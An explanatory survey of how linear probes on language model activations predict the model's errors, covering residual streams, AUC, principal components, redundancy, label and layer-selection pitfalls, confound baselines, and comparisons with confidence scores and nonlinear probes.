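# Predicting language model errors with linear probes on redundant activations

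## Activations, linear probes and redundant features

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes its input from inside a neural network. Researchers fit probes to language models for many purposes, including predicting whether the model's answer is wrong. Once fitted, a probe needs only one weighted sum per answer to give a warning, with no second model and no search for the facts. However, a language model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers that contain much of the same information, while researchers often have only a few hundred to a few thousand answers marked right or wrong. The result therefore depends a good deal on how the probe's designer treats the overlap.

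### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as a plain sum:

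new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

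An activation is the vector of length d that the model computes at one layer and one token position. In Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096. Elhage and colleagues give a range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A model with 30 layers that writes a 200-token answer produces 6,000 activations, so anyone who builds a probe must first choose a layer and a position.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. It is therefore safer to think in terms of directions, which are unit vectors in activation space that generally mix many coordinates. This matters for methods that keep some coordinates and drop others, because which coordinates look useful depends on the choice of axes.

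### What a linear probe computes

A probe has one weight for each coordinate of the activation h and one constant b. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant:

score = w·h + b

The probe turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which maps a score of 0 to 0.5, large positive scores to nearly 1 and large negative scores to nearly 0. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.3) and b = −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the sigmoid gives 0.69. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this form and labels wrong answers 1, so the output is a probability of error.

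Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that the probabilities agree with known labels, while the language model stays fixed. For Llama-2-7B, w and b together contain 4,097 numbers to estimate. A probe can also predict a quantity instead of a class, using linear regression without the sigmoid. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses regression to predict the expected share of successful attempts at a question, and the sigmoid form to predict success or failure.

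A linear probe with one output reads activations only along the direction of w, so two activations that differ only at right angles to w get the same score. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the information is absent from the activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether a representation contains information from whether that information can be decoded linearly, and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. A probe can also succeed by using a direction that predicts a quantity well but plays no part in the model's computation.

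### Three targets under one name

Researchers use "error" to mean at least three different things, and a probe that predicts one does not necessarily predict the others.

Predicting a model's mistakes usually means predicting which of its own generated answers are wrong. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions, such as the capital of Connecticut, let it answer freely, and compared each answer with a reference ("Hartford") to get the error label. They used 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Others do the reverse, which only flips the sign of the probe's weights. More importantly, the label depends on both the question and the model, so the labels change when another model answers the same questions.

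The label also depends on the marking rule. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, note that some papers require an exact match with the reference and others accept any answer with the same meaning, and that researchers then compare the results as if they measured the same thing. Under exact match, "10 cents" is an error when the reference reads "$0.10". A probe fitted to such labels learns quirks of the marking rule along with the model's mistakes. The label can also be a number instead of a yes or no. For multiple-choice questions, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) uses an option's ideal probability minus the probability the model assigned, so a correct option with probability 0.7 gets the label 0.3, and a wrong option with probability 0.2 gets −0.2.

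Other studies probe for errors in the text a model reads rather than in its own answers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave models short true statements and false ones, such as a sentence that places Chicago in Canada. The label describes the statement, so it is the same for every model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) places errors of five types in the text that the model reads, then tests whether a probe trained on four types also detects the remaining one. A direction that separates true from false sentences written by a researcher may not separate a model's own right answers from its wrong ones. Marks and Tegmark chose statements about facts that their models had very likely learned, but a model that gives a wrong answer may not have learned the fact that would contradict it.

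The remaining target is the loss on the next token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An informal forum post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, fits a closely related quantity in a small Llama model, the raw score of the correct next token before the model converts scores to probabilities. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, labelled a token 1 if its loss was higher than expected from the model's confidence and the length of the activation, and states that this is not a claim about correct reasoning or truth. That caution is justified, because the loss can be high even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, the word after "the committee met on" may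 be "Tuesday" or "Thursday".

### Measuring a probe with AUC

The usual measure of a probe's success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Here are made-up scores for five answers.

| Answer | Probe's probability of error | Mark |
|---|---|---|
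| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.6 | right |
| C | 0.4 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | right |
| E | 0.1 | right |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. Wrong answer A scores higher than right answers B, D and E, so three pairs are in the correct order. Wrong answer C scores higher than D and E but lower than B, which adds two. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

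The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so nobody has to pick a cut-off above which an answer counts as suspect. Accuracy does depend on the cut-off. This probe classifies three of the five answers correctly with a cut-off of 0.5 and four with a cut-off of 0.35. Accuracy can also be high for a probe that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right nine times in ten, a probe that gives every answer the same low score is 90% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5. The AUC doesn't measure whether the probe's probabilities match the actual error rates, and halving every probability in the table would leave it at 0.83.

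### Variance, principal components and redundancy

Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, and four answers gave the points (−2.9, −3.1), (−1.1, −0.9), (0.9, 1.1) and (3.1, 2.9). Each coordinate averages zero. The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance from its mean, which is 5.01 for both. The covariance is the average product of the two coordinates' deviations from their means. It is positive when the coordinates rise and fall together, and here it is 4.99, almost as large as the variances.

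When plotted, the four points lie close to a diagonal line. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs along the diagonal and the other across it, the variance is 10 along the diagonal and 0.02 across it. These two directions are the principal components of the data. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Positions along different components have zero covariance. The calculation doesn't use labels.

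The two original coordinates are redundant, because each can be predicted from the other to within 0.2. A probe could put a weight of 1 on either coordinate, or one half on each, and its scores would hardly change. Statisticians call such close dependence collinearity. It leaves almost no variance in some direction, here the one across the diagonal. In a real activation, redundancy may be harder to spot, because a combination of many coordinates can predict another coordinate that doesn't resemble any one of them.

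The thin direction can still be useful for classification. Suppose the two outer points are wrong answers and the two inner points are right ones. No single cut-off along the diagonal separates them. Across the diagonal, however, the wrong answers both sit at about 0.14 and the right ones at about −0.14, so a direction with 0.2% of the total variance classifies all four correctly. If the wrong answers were instead the two points at the upper end, the diagonal would separate them from the right ones, and the thin direction would not help. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) moves from plots of principal components to probes because directions of maximal variance need not line up with what the task requires.

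Published probes work at a much larger scale. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) has 2,000 training examples and joins activations from three token positions into 10,752 features per layer. It then reduces these to 128 principal components, citing "substantial redundancy across token positions". *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) joins activations from three layers over four passes through the same network, which gives 24,576 features. Such a vector necessarily contains some overlap, since the residual stream at a later layer still contains much of what was there earlier. *Hidden Error Awareness* trains its probe on only 100 mathematics problems.

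Error labels are scarce because each one requires a question with a known answer, a generated reply and a judgement. Labels for next-token loss are plentiful because every token of ordinary text supplies one. In a model with d = 896, Carmichael found that the signal reached its full strength only above roughly 600 tokens per dimension, or more than half a million tokens. That target is subtle, and predicting errors may take fewer examples, but a few thousand marked answers is still far below that number. When a probe has more weights than examples, many different probes can fit the same labels equally well, and the choice between them has to depend on something other than the data.

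Designers can make that choice in four ways. They can keep every coordinate and penalise large weights, usually in proportion to their squared size (the ridge penalty). They can keep a small set of coordinates and discard the rest. They can keep only the leading principal components, which are the directions of highest variance, without using the labels. Or they can project the activations onto directions chosen partly from the labels, as in partial least squares, linear discriminant analysis and the difference between class means.

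The approaches can be combined. *Operational Proto-Introspection*, for example, reduces its vector to principal components and then penalises the weights. All of the approaches produce one weight vector over the original coordinates, so one can compare the resulting directions across methods. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) explains that a probe fitted on 64 principal components translates back into such a vector, with no weight outside those components.

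### From layer diagnostics to error probes

Researchers have worried about too many features since the term "probe" was introduced. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* for linear classifiers that they fitted separately to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. Neuroscientists were already using a similar method, multi-voxel pattern analysis, which applies linear classifiers to brain scans. Keller and Eisenmann call the two methods essentially equivalent.

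In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last of sixteen blocks. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, so the information must become easier for a linear classifier to use. In a small network for handwritten digits, the random early layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training, so low probe error does not prove that training put the information there.

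Some early layers in Alain and Bengio's experiments had a few million features. To reduce that number, they suggested taking a random subset, pooling neighbouring values or projecting to fewer dimensions, and they warned that a probe that merely overfits gives a meaningless measurement. They also noted that a probe can test for any factor, not only the labels the network was trained on.

By 2023 several groups had trained probes for truthfulness on language models, but their results were contested. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark responded by using simple, unambiguous statements that differed in little besides their truth. In the larger Llama 2 models, true and false statements separated visibly along the first two principal components. The separation was this clean partly because the choice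 of statements had removed most other sources of variance.

Orgad and colleagues studied errors in freely generated answers and showed that a probe's ability to detect them depends heavily on which token it reads. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) applied the probe earlier, after the model had processed the question but before it had produced any of its answer. *Hidden Error Awareness* applies it later, at the last token of a complete written chain of reasoning.

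## How an error probe is built and how well it predicts

Fitting the weights is the quick part of building an error probe. The results depend more on how the designer collects and marks the model's answers, which of the model's activations the probe uses, and whether the test questions are new to the probe. A mistake in any of these can make the probe look much better or worse than it is.

### Collecting and marking the answers

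The designer of an error probe needs questions with checkable answers, including enough that the model gets wrong. The more capable the model, the more questions it takes to find enough errors. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 319,972 additions with sums below 1,000. It got 3,329 wrong, about 1%. For their probes, they selected 800 of these additions, balanced between right and wrong answers.

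The next step is to mark each answer right or wrong, which is easy for arithmetic and nearly as easy for programming. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (d = 2,560) and ran each program against the task's unit tests. The first attempt passed on 40.1% of the tasks. Even with this objective test, some programs may have been marked wrong only because they were long, since Di Cicco stopped the model after 1,024 tokens and a program cut off in the middle would fail its tests.

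Free-form answers need a judge, such as a string-matching rule or another language model, and judges make mistakes. For example, a probe might have a true AUC of 0.9 on 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong. If the judge mismarks one answer in ten at random, the answers marked wrong will include 90 wrong ones and 90 right ones, and the measured AUC will drop to about 0.70. Mistakes that follow a pattern can instead raise the measured AUC. If the judge tends to reject long answers, a probe that detects length will seem to predict errors better than it does.

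### Before, during or after the answer

The earliest useful position for a probe is the end of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. Di Cicco uses the last prompt token. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tries several of the fixed tokens that close the prompt and keeps the one that works best on validation data. Predicting an error at this stage takes one pass over the question, and the system can still send the question to a stronger model. However, the probe's input doesn't include the answer, so a right and a wrong answer sampled for the same question get the same score.

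A probe that reads later can use the answer itself. In a long reply, the last token may be far from the answer, so Orgad and colleagues located the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" within a longer sentence, and found that probes detected errors better there. This requires an extra step to find those tokens, which is easier in structured outputs. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, studied tool calls, which are requests that a model writes for another program to execute, such as a weather lookup with a city and a date. They gave 18 models 750 requests each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and read the last token of each call. Sun and colleagues read the equals sign, just before the first digit of the result.

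Researchers can also build a probe without having the model generate answers. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, which supplies correct and incorrect answers to each question. They fed the model each question and answer as finished text and read the activation at the last token. This method, called teacher forcing, needs no judge and makes wrong answers as easy to get as right ones.

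This setting differs from deployment in ways that affect the score. In deployment, a user has one answer, written by the model, and wants to know whether to trust it. In Cho and colleagues' data, each question appears with both right and wrong answers, so the probe has to tell the answers apart and can't rely on the question's difficulty. With generated answers, difficulty alone may identify many of the errors. The model also usually gives its own false answers a fairly high probability, whereas it might never have written the supplied ones. When Cho and colleagues compared 200 generated answers with the reference answers, none matched exactly and only 13 matched in part. They state that theirs is not the deployment setting, and they leave generated answers to later work, partly because automatic judges are unreliable.

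Yeats and colleagues generated the tool calls with fast software that exposes only the last layer, then passed each model its own calls again to record the other layers. This second pass is harmless because each model wrote the calls it was given, so the labels still describe its own mistakes.

### Choosing a layer

Designers usually fit one probe per layer and keep the best. If they choose it by its score on the test questions, that score is too high because it partly reflects luck on those questions. If 32 layers were equally good and their test AUCs varied independently around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest AUC would be about 0.06 too high on average. Real layers share much of their information, so the upward bias is smaller.

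Nested cross-validation avoids the problem. Di Cicco first sets aside 20% of the tasks, then uses five-fold cross-validation on the other 80% to compare every combination of layer and penalty strength. Each combination is trained on four fifths of these tasks and scored on the remaining fifth, and this repeats until every fifth has been used for scoring. Di Cicco then refits the probe on the full 80% with the best-scoring combination and scores it once on the tasks set aside. The procedure runs 50 times with different random splits.

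In this case the choice of layer hardly mattered. Di Cicco examined only the top eight of the model's 36 layers, and their average cross-validation AUCs ranged from 0.873 to 0.878. The best layer varied between splits. It was layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. There is therefore little evidence that correctness is represented specifically in layer 30. In a similar check on two models, Cho and colleagues found that the AUCs varied by 0.005 and 0.026.

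A validation set can also be too small to support the choice of probe settings. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* selects the layer, token position and penalty together. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting, the AUC was 0.850 on 1,500 validation problems from the MATH dataset and 0.860 on the test set. On questions from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), with only 160 validation problems, the AUC fell from 0.757 on validation to 0.691 on the test set. The paper quotes the test scores, which are the right ones to quote.

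### Standardising and fitting

Some activation coordinates vary over a much wider range than others. A coordinate with a wide range needs only a small weight to affect the score, so the penalty on weights restricts it less. Standardising corrects this by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every coordinate mean 0 and variance 1. The means and standard deviations must be computed from the training questions alone, or information about the test questions leaks into the fit. The leak is small for scaling, but it can be serious for any step that uses the labels, such as a supervised projection.

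Logistic regression then looks for the weights that minimise

total loss = sum of log losses + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The log loss of an answer is −log p if the answer is wrong and −log(1 − p) if it is right, where p is the probability the probe gives that the answer is wrong. When p is 0.69, the loss is 0.37 if the answer is wrong and 1.17 if it is right. The other term in the training objective is the ridge penalty. A probe with more weights than training answers can usually separate the training set perfectly, and without the penalty its weights would then grow without limit.

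Scikit-learn, the software library that most of these researchers use, sets the penalty's strength with a parameter called C, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Yeats and colleagues fix C at 1, and Cho and colleagues fix it at 0.1. Di Cicco uses cross-validation to select from five values between 0.001 and 10. The value selected most often was 0.001, the strongest penalty tested, so an even stronger one might have done better.

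### Keeping related answers together

A random split into training and test sets gives a fair test only if the items are independent. TruthfulQA has several answers per question, and many are paraphrases of each other. Suppose "You can see the Great Wall from space" is in the training set and "The Great Wall is visible from space" is in the test set. The probe can label the second sentence correctly because it resembles the first, so the test measures recognition instead of error detection.

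Grouped cross-validation keeps all items from one question on the same side of the train-test split. Cho and colleagues split their data this way. They also wrote five paraphrases of each answer and still got an AUC of 0.926 on unseen paraphrases, with no question appearing in both training and test sets. Di Cicco's data need no grouping because each task contributes only its first attempt. Problems made from the same template also need to be grouped. For example, Sun and colleagues produced word problems by putting new numbers into existing stories, so versions of the same story differ only in their numbers.

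### Scores on five tasks

| Study | Task and model | Activation read at | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Cicco | Programming, Qwen3-4B | Last prompt token | AUC 0.881 |
| *LLMs Encode Their Failures* | MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | End of the prompt | AUC 0.845 |
| Sun and colleagues | Three-digit addition, Gemma 2 2B | Equals sign | Accuracy above 90%, balanced set |
| Yeats and colleagues | Tool calls, most models and layers | Last token of the call | AUC above 0.80 |
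| Cho and colleagues | TruthfulQA, 11 models | Last token of a supplied answer | AUC 0.80 to 0.97 |

The tasks and the kinds of answer differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. Not every row describes a plain linear probe on the full activation. Di Cicco first reduces the activation to the principal components that hold 95% of its variance, and Sun and colleagues use detectors that are not linear as a whole.

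Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008 around the 0.881, but this interval is for the average over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. A new set of tasks could change the result by more. Yeats and colleagues' tool-call scores are less reliable because each test set contains only about 20 to 37 errors. They test on 30% of 750 calls, and the models they kept for analysis got between 9% and 16% of the calls wrong. Scores averaged roughly 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion, and the best layers were in the middle or later part of the network.

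A probe with a respectable AUC can still raise many false alarms. Yeats and colleagues report that when the cut-off is low enough to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probe also flags about 34% of the right calls in 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% in the smaller ones. If 100 of 1,000 calls are wrong, a probe on a large model correctly flags 90 wrong calls but also flags about 306 right ones.

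The arithmetic result weakens in the same way outside its balanced test set. Suppose a detector flags 90% of wrong sums and 10% of right ones. On a balanced set, nine in ten of its flags are correct. But Gemma gets only about 100 in 10,000 ordinary sums wrong, so the detector would flag 90 wrong sums and 990 right ones, and only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

Sun and colleagues also tried using a detector to correct errors. They applied it to 685 addition steps in worked solutions to word problems; about half of the steps were wrong. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. They then asked the model to redo each flagged step, but even the most effective prompt corrected only 11.8% of the wrong steps it had flagged.

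### Length, wording and difficulty

A probe may predict errors partly from a simple property of the question, such as its length. Di Cicco found that the number of tokens in the prompt predicts failure with an AUC of 0.657. To remove this effect, Di Cicco fitted a line predicting each activation coordinate from prompt length, subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on the remainder. The probe's AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.842. This procedure removes only linear effects of length, but three kinds of nonlinear model given only prompt length did no better than 0.657.

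Length is a weak baseline, though. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* adds a baseline called TF-IDF, which counts the words in a question, gives less weight to common ones and uses no information from inside the model. The paper applies it to the same programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, to predict whether at least one of five programs will pass. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, the word counts reached AUCs of 0.86 and 0.84, close to the probes' 0.91 and 0.90. Length alone reached 0.64 and 0.61. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the word counts did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. Much of the information a probe uses to predict programming errors may therefore be present in the wording of the task. Di Cicco made no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 0.842 could be explained by wording alone.

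The probes lead more clearly in mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a majority vote over five answers, the AUCs on two large test sets were as follows.

| Predictor | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.845 | 0.784 |
| TF-IDF | 0.761 | 0.568 |
| Question length | 0.68 | 0.59 |

A probe could also be detecting how hard a question is for anyone, which would make it less useful for monitoring a particular model. The AMC questions can be used to test this because they have difficulty ratings calculated from school students' results. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* finds that a linear probe predicts these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicts the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, the probe trained on the model's results predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the true student ratings did at every reasoning setting,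 so some of what it detects must be specific to the model.

The tool-call results need a control of this kind because, in the benchmark, the same model is far less accurate on Java and JavaScript tools than on Python ones. For watt-tool-70B, the published accuracies imply that 48 of its 66 wrong calls were in Java or JavaScript, compared with 102 of its 684 correct calls. A rule that flags every Java and JavaScript call would therefore catch 73% of the errors and leave 85% of the correct calls unflagged. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the average of these two shares, which is 0.79, very close to the 0.80 that most of the probes exceed. The probes on large models may well do better than this rule, but nobody can tell how well they predict errors, apart from differences between languages, until someone tests them within each programming language.

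Using supplied answers avoids most such shortcuts, because the same questions are paired with both right and wrong answers. Cho and colleagues found that answer length alone gave an AUC of 0.54.

### What a probe adds to output confidence

A language model's token probabilities already serve as a confidence signal, so a probe is worth adding only if it detects errors that this signal misses.

Carmichael measured how much a probe's prediction of next-token loss overlaps with the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its top choice. The method, a partial correlation, ranks tokens by probe score, loss and confidence, uses the confidence ranks to predict the other two sets of ranks, and correlates what is left over. It also controls for the length of the activation. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the controls reduced the correlation between probe score and loss from 0.514 to 0.289,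 almost entirely because of the confidence control. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range from 43.8% for GPT-2 to 75.8%.

The remaining signal is real but modest. When Carmichael also controlled for the spread of the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, GPT-2's figure fell to 0.211. In a practical test, the probe and the confidence signal each flagged the 20% of tokens they ranked as most likely to be errors. A token counted as an error if its loss was above the median. On GPT-2, the probe caught 14.9% of all errors without help from the confidence signal. A random flag would have caught 13.0%, because any two signals that disagree will catch some different errors. Carmichael gives no such random baseline for the headline figure, that a probe catches about one in eight errors missed by confidence on question-answering tasks.

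These numbers may overstate the overlap for whole answers. Next-token loss is calculated from the model's probabilities, so it is closely linked to confidence by definition, while an answer's correctness also depends on facts about the world.

Cho and colleagues compared probes with several output-based methods on that target. In one of these, P(True), the model is given a question and a proposed answer, and the score is the probability it assigns to the answer being true. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while a score based on the activation's distance from the average activations for right and wrong answers reached 0.93. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.64 for P(True) and 0.94 for an ordinary logistic probe on the same model and dataset, so the gap is large either way. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how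 much their meanings differ, scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on the four models tested.

The advantage disappears on three more ordinary datasets, which cover science questions, common-sense questions and fact checking. P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on these, and the distance score reached 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to TruthfulQA's questions, which tend to elicit popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception gives it a high probability, so every measure based on the output reflects the same mistake. They therefore don't claim that internal signals are better in general.

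A probe can be useful even when it is no more accurate than the alternative, because it can be much cheaper. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses probes' predictions of success to choose which of five models should answer each question, and compares this with a rule based on how much five sampled answers from each model agree. On MATH, the probes led to 92.1% correct answers for $12.56, and the agreement rule to 92.4% for $77.88. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the agreement rule was more accurate, at 95.8% against 94.5%, but cost about eleven times as much.

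These results suggest that a probe is most useful when a model is confidently wrong, and when generating several answers takes too much compute. For ordinary questions, a claim that a probe detects hidden knowledge needs a confidence baseline on the same answers. Di Cicco and Yeats and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network with one hidden layer (an MLP), can use patterns that no single direction captures. Its clearest advantage is on GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, where *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports an average AUC of 0.76 for the MLP and 0.64 for the linear probe. The paper suggests that long reasoning leaves the signal in the activations but makes it harder for a linear probe to detect.

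The figures for the separate datasets tell a different story.

| Dataset | Test problems | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The linear probe scores higher on both large datasets. The MLP has the higher average only because of AIME, a hard competition with 30 problems in the test set. The model solved 28 of them (93.3%), so the AUC depends on how the probe ranks the two wrong answers against the 28 right ones. Of those 56 pairs, the linear probe ordered 21 correctly and the MLP 48. Moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by 0.5. The AMC questions would make a better test, but the two probes' published scores there are identical to three decimals at all three reasoning settings, which is more likely a copying error than a tie.

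There is more support for the related claim that linear probes get worse as the model reasons for longer, but it doesn't hold on every dataset. From low to high reasoning, the AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.691 on AMC and from 0.767 to 0.680 on GSM8K. On MATH, the largest set, it stayed at about 0.85.

In arithmetic, the pattern that marks an error is likely to be nonlinear. Sun and colleagues trained one probe to read the first digit the model was about to write and another to read the first digit of the true sum, and predicted an error when the two disagreed. Suppose the activation encoded each digit along its own direction. The answer is wrong whether the model's digit is too high or too low, but a weighted sum of the two digits can't be high in both cases and low when they match. A single linear probe would therefore miss many errors.

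The activations also represented the digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0. A linear regression that predicted the digit as a number failed at every layer, while probes that read an angle, or gave each digit its own weights, reached about 92%. The detectors' accuracy of over 90% therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but it is not evidence of a single "error direction". Sun and colleagues did not train a linear probe directly on correctness.

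In two other studies, nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Carmichael tuned MLPs on seven models where the linear probe worked, and the correlation with loss rose by 0.02 to 0.07. Cho and colleagues tried several nonlinear classifiers after a supervised projection, and on nine models all of them came within 0.02 AUC of the linear probe.

An MLP can also do much worse than a linear probe when there are few labels. With 256 hidden units and d = 4,096, it has more than a million weights. On programming tasks with 458 training examples, the MLP for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0.56, compared with 0.91 for the linear probe. With 640 AMC training questions, the MLP's predictions of GPT-OSS-20B's success rate at high reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the actual rate, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. A linear probe is the better default for a dataset of this size, unless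 there is a specific reason, as in arithmetic, to expect that errors don't lie along one direction.

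## How redundant activations are and what this does to a linear fit

The harm from having more weights than labelled answers depends on how the activations vary, especially on how many directions have almost no variance.

Researchers use "redundancy" for overlapping information among the coordinates of one activation, among layers, or among token positions. If coordinates overlap, we can't tell from the data which of them should get the weight. If layers overlap, concatenating several of them produces a much longer vector with little new information. If token positions overlap, a thousand tokens provide fewer than a thousand independent examples.

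### Overlap among the coordinates of one activation

One way to measure overlap is by how unevenly the principal components share the variance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) does this with the number of components needed to hold 90% of the variance and with the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. The ratio is 1 if one component has all the variance, and d if all d components have the same amount. Quemy recorded activations from six models on Wikipedia text and found these results at the final layer.

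| Model | d | Participation ratio | Components holding 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 309 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 |
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 31 | 456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 |

Redundancy can differ greatly between the final layer and the others. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the participation ratio is only 1.09. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the first component's share of the variance in every layer of Pythia-160M. The share rises from 5% at the input to 93% in the middle layers, then falls to 6% after the final normalisation, which rescales the activation. In untrained copies of the network, the share stays between about 4% and 5%, so training must produce the concentration. Quemy found no such concentration in the smaller Pythia-70m, which suggests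 that the pattern can differ even between sizes of one model family.

Variance can be concentrated in a few principal components even when the coordinates aren't redundant. Suppose 100 coordinates are independent, and one has a variance of 1,000 while the other 99 each have a variance of 1. The first principal component then holds 91% of the variance and the participation ratio is 1.2, but no coordinate can predict any other. Language models have a few coordinates with extremely large values, called massive activations, usually at particular tokens such as the first one in a text. Standardising the coordinates removes differences in scale and leaves the correlations, so the principal components of standardised activations are a better measure of redundancy. An error probe also uses activations from one chosen position per answer, where the variance may be spread differently from the average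 over all tokens.

Pooling activations across layers can also distort measurements of redundancy. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components hold 40% to 90% of the variance in six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. It pools activations from every layer, so some of the leading components may mainly reflect differences between layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measures layers separately and finds that the spread of variance across components changes with depth, in opposite ways in different model families. Anyone fitting a probe therefore needs to measure the components at the layer and position the probe will use.

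Another approach is to remove coordinates and see how much performance falls. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), an early example, found that a small, carefully selected set of coordinates from two language models was enough for good performance on several tasks. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, showed that the selection was unnecessary in image classifiers. They trained probes on random subsets of the last layer's coordinates, which they call neurons. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, a probe on a random 20% of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy.

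Nanda and colleagues also compared each random subset with the same number of leading principal components. The components did better when the subset was smaller than about 20% of the layer's width. For larger subsets, the two did about equally well, while the components with the lowest variance did much worse. A sufficiently large random subset seems to capture nearly as much of the variation as any equal number of directions could.

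How many neurons a network can lose depends on the task. ResNet-50 could lose 90% of its neurons on CIFAR-10 and still keep 90% of its full accuracy, but it could lose only 20% of them on a dataset with 102 types of flower. The width of the layer also matters, since a version of the network with only eight neurons in its last layer needed almost all of them.

This may not apply to error probes, for two reasons. These networks classify images, and the axes of ResNet-50's last layer are meaningful in themselves because the network sets negative values to zero there. Random mixtures of neurons did clearly worse than random single neurons, which confirms that the axes mattered. The axes of a language model's residual stream are mostly arbitrary, so there is less reason to expect the same difference.

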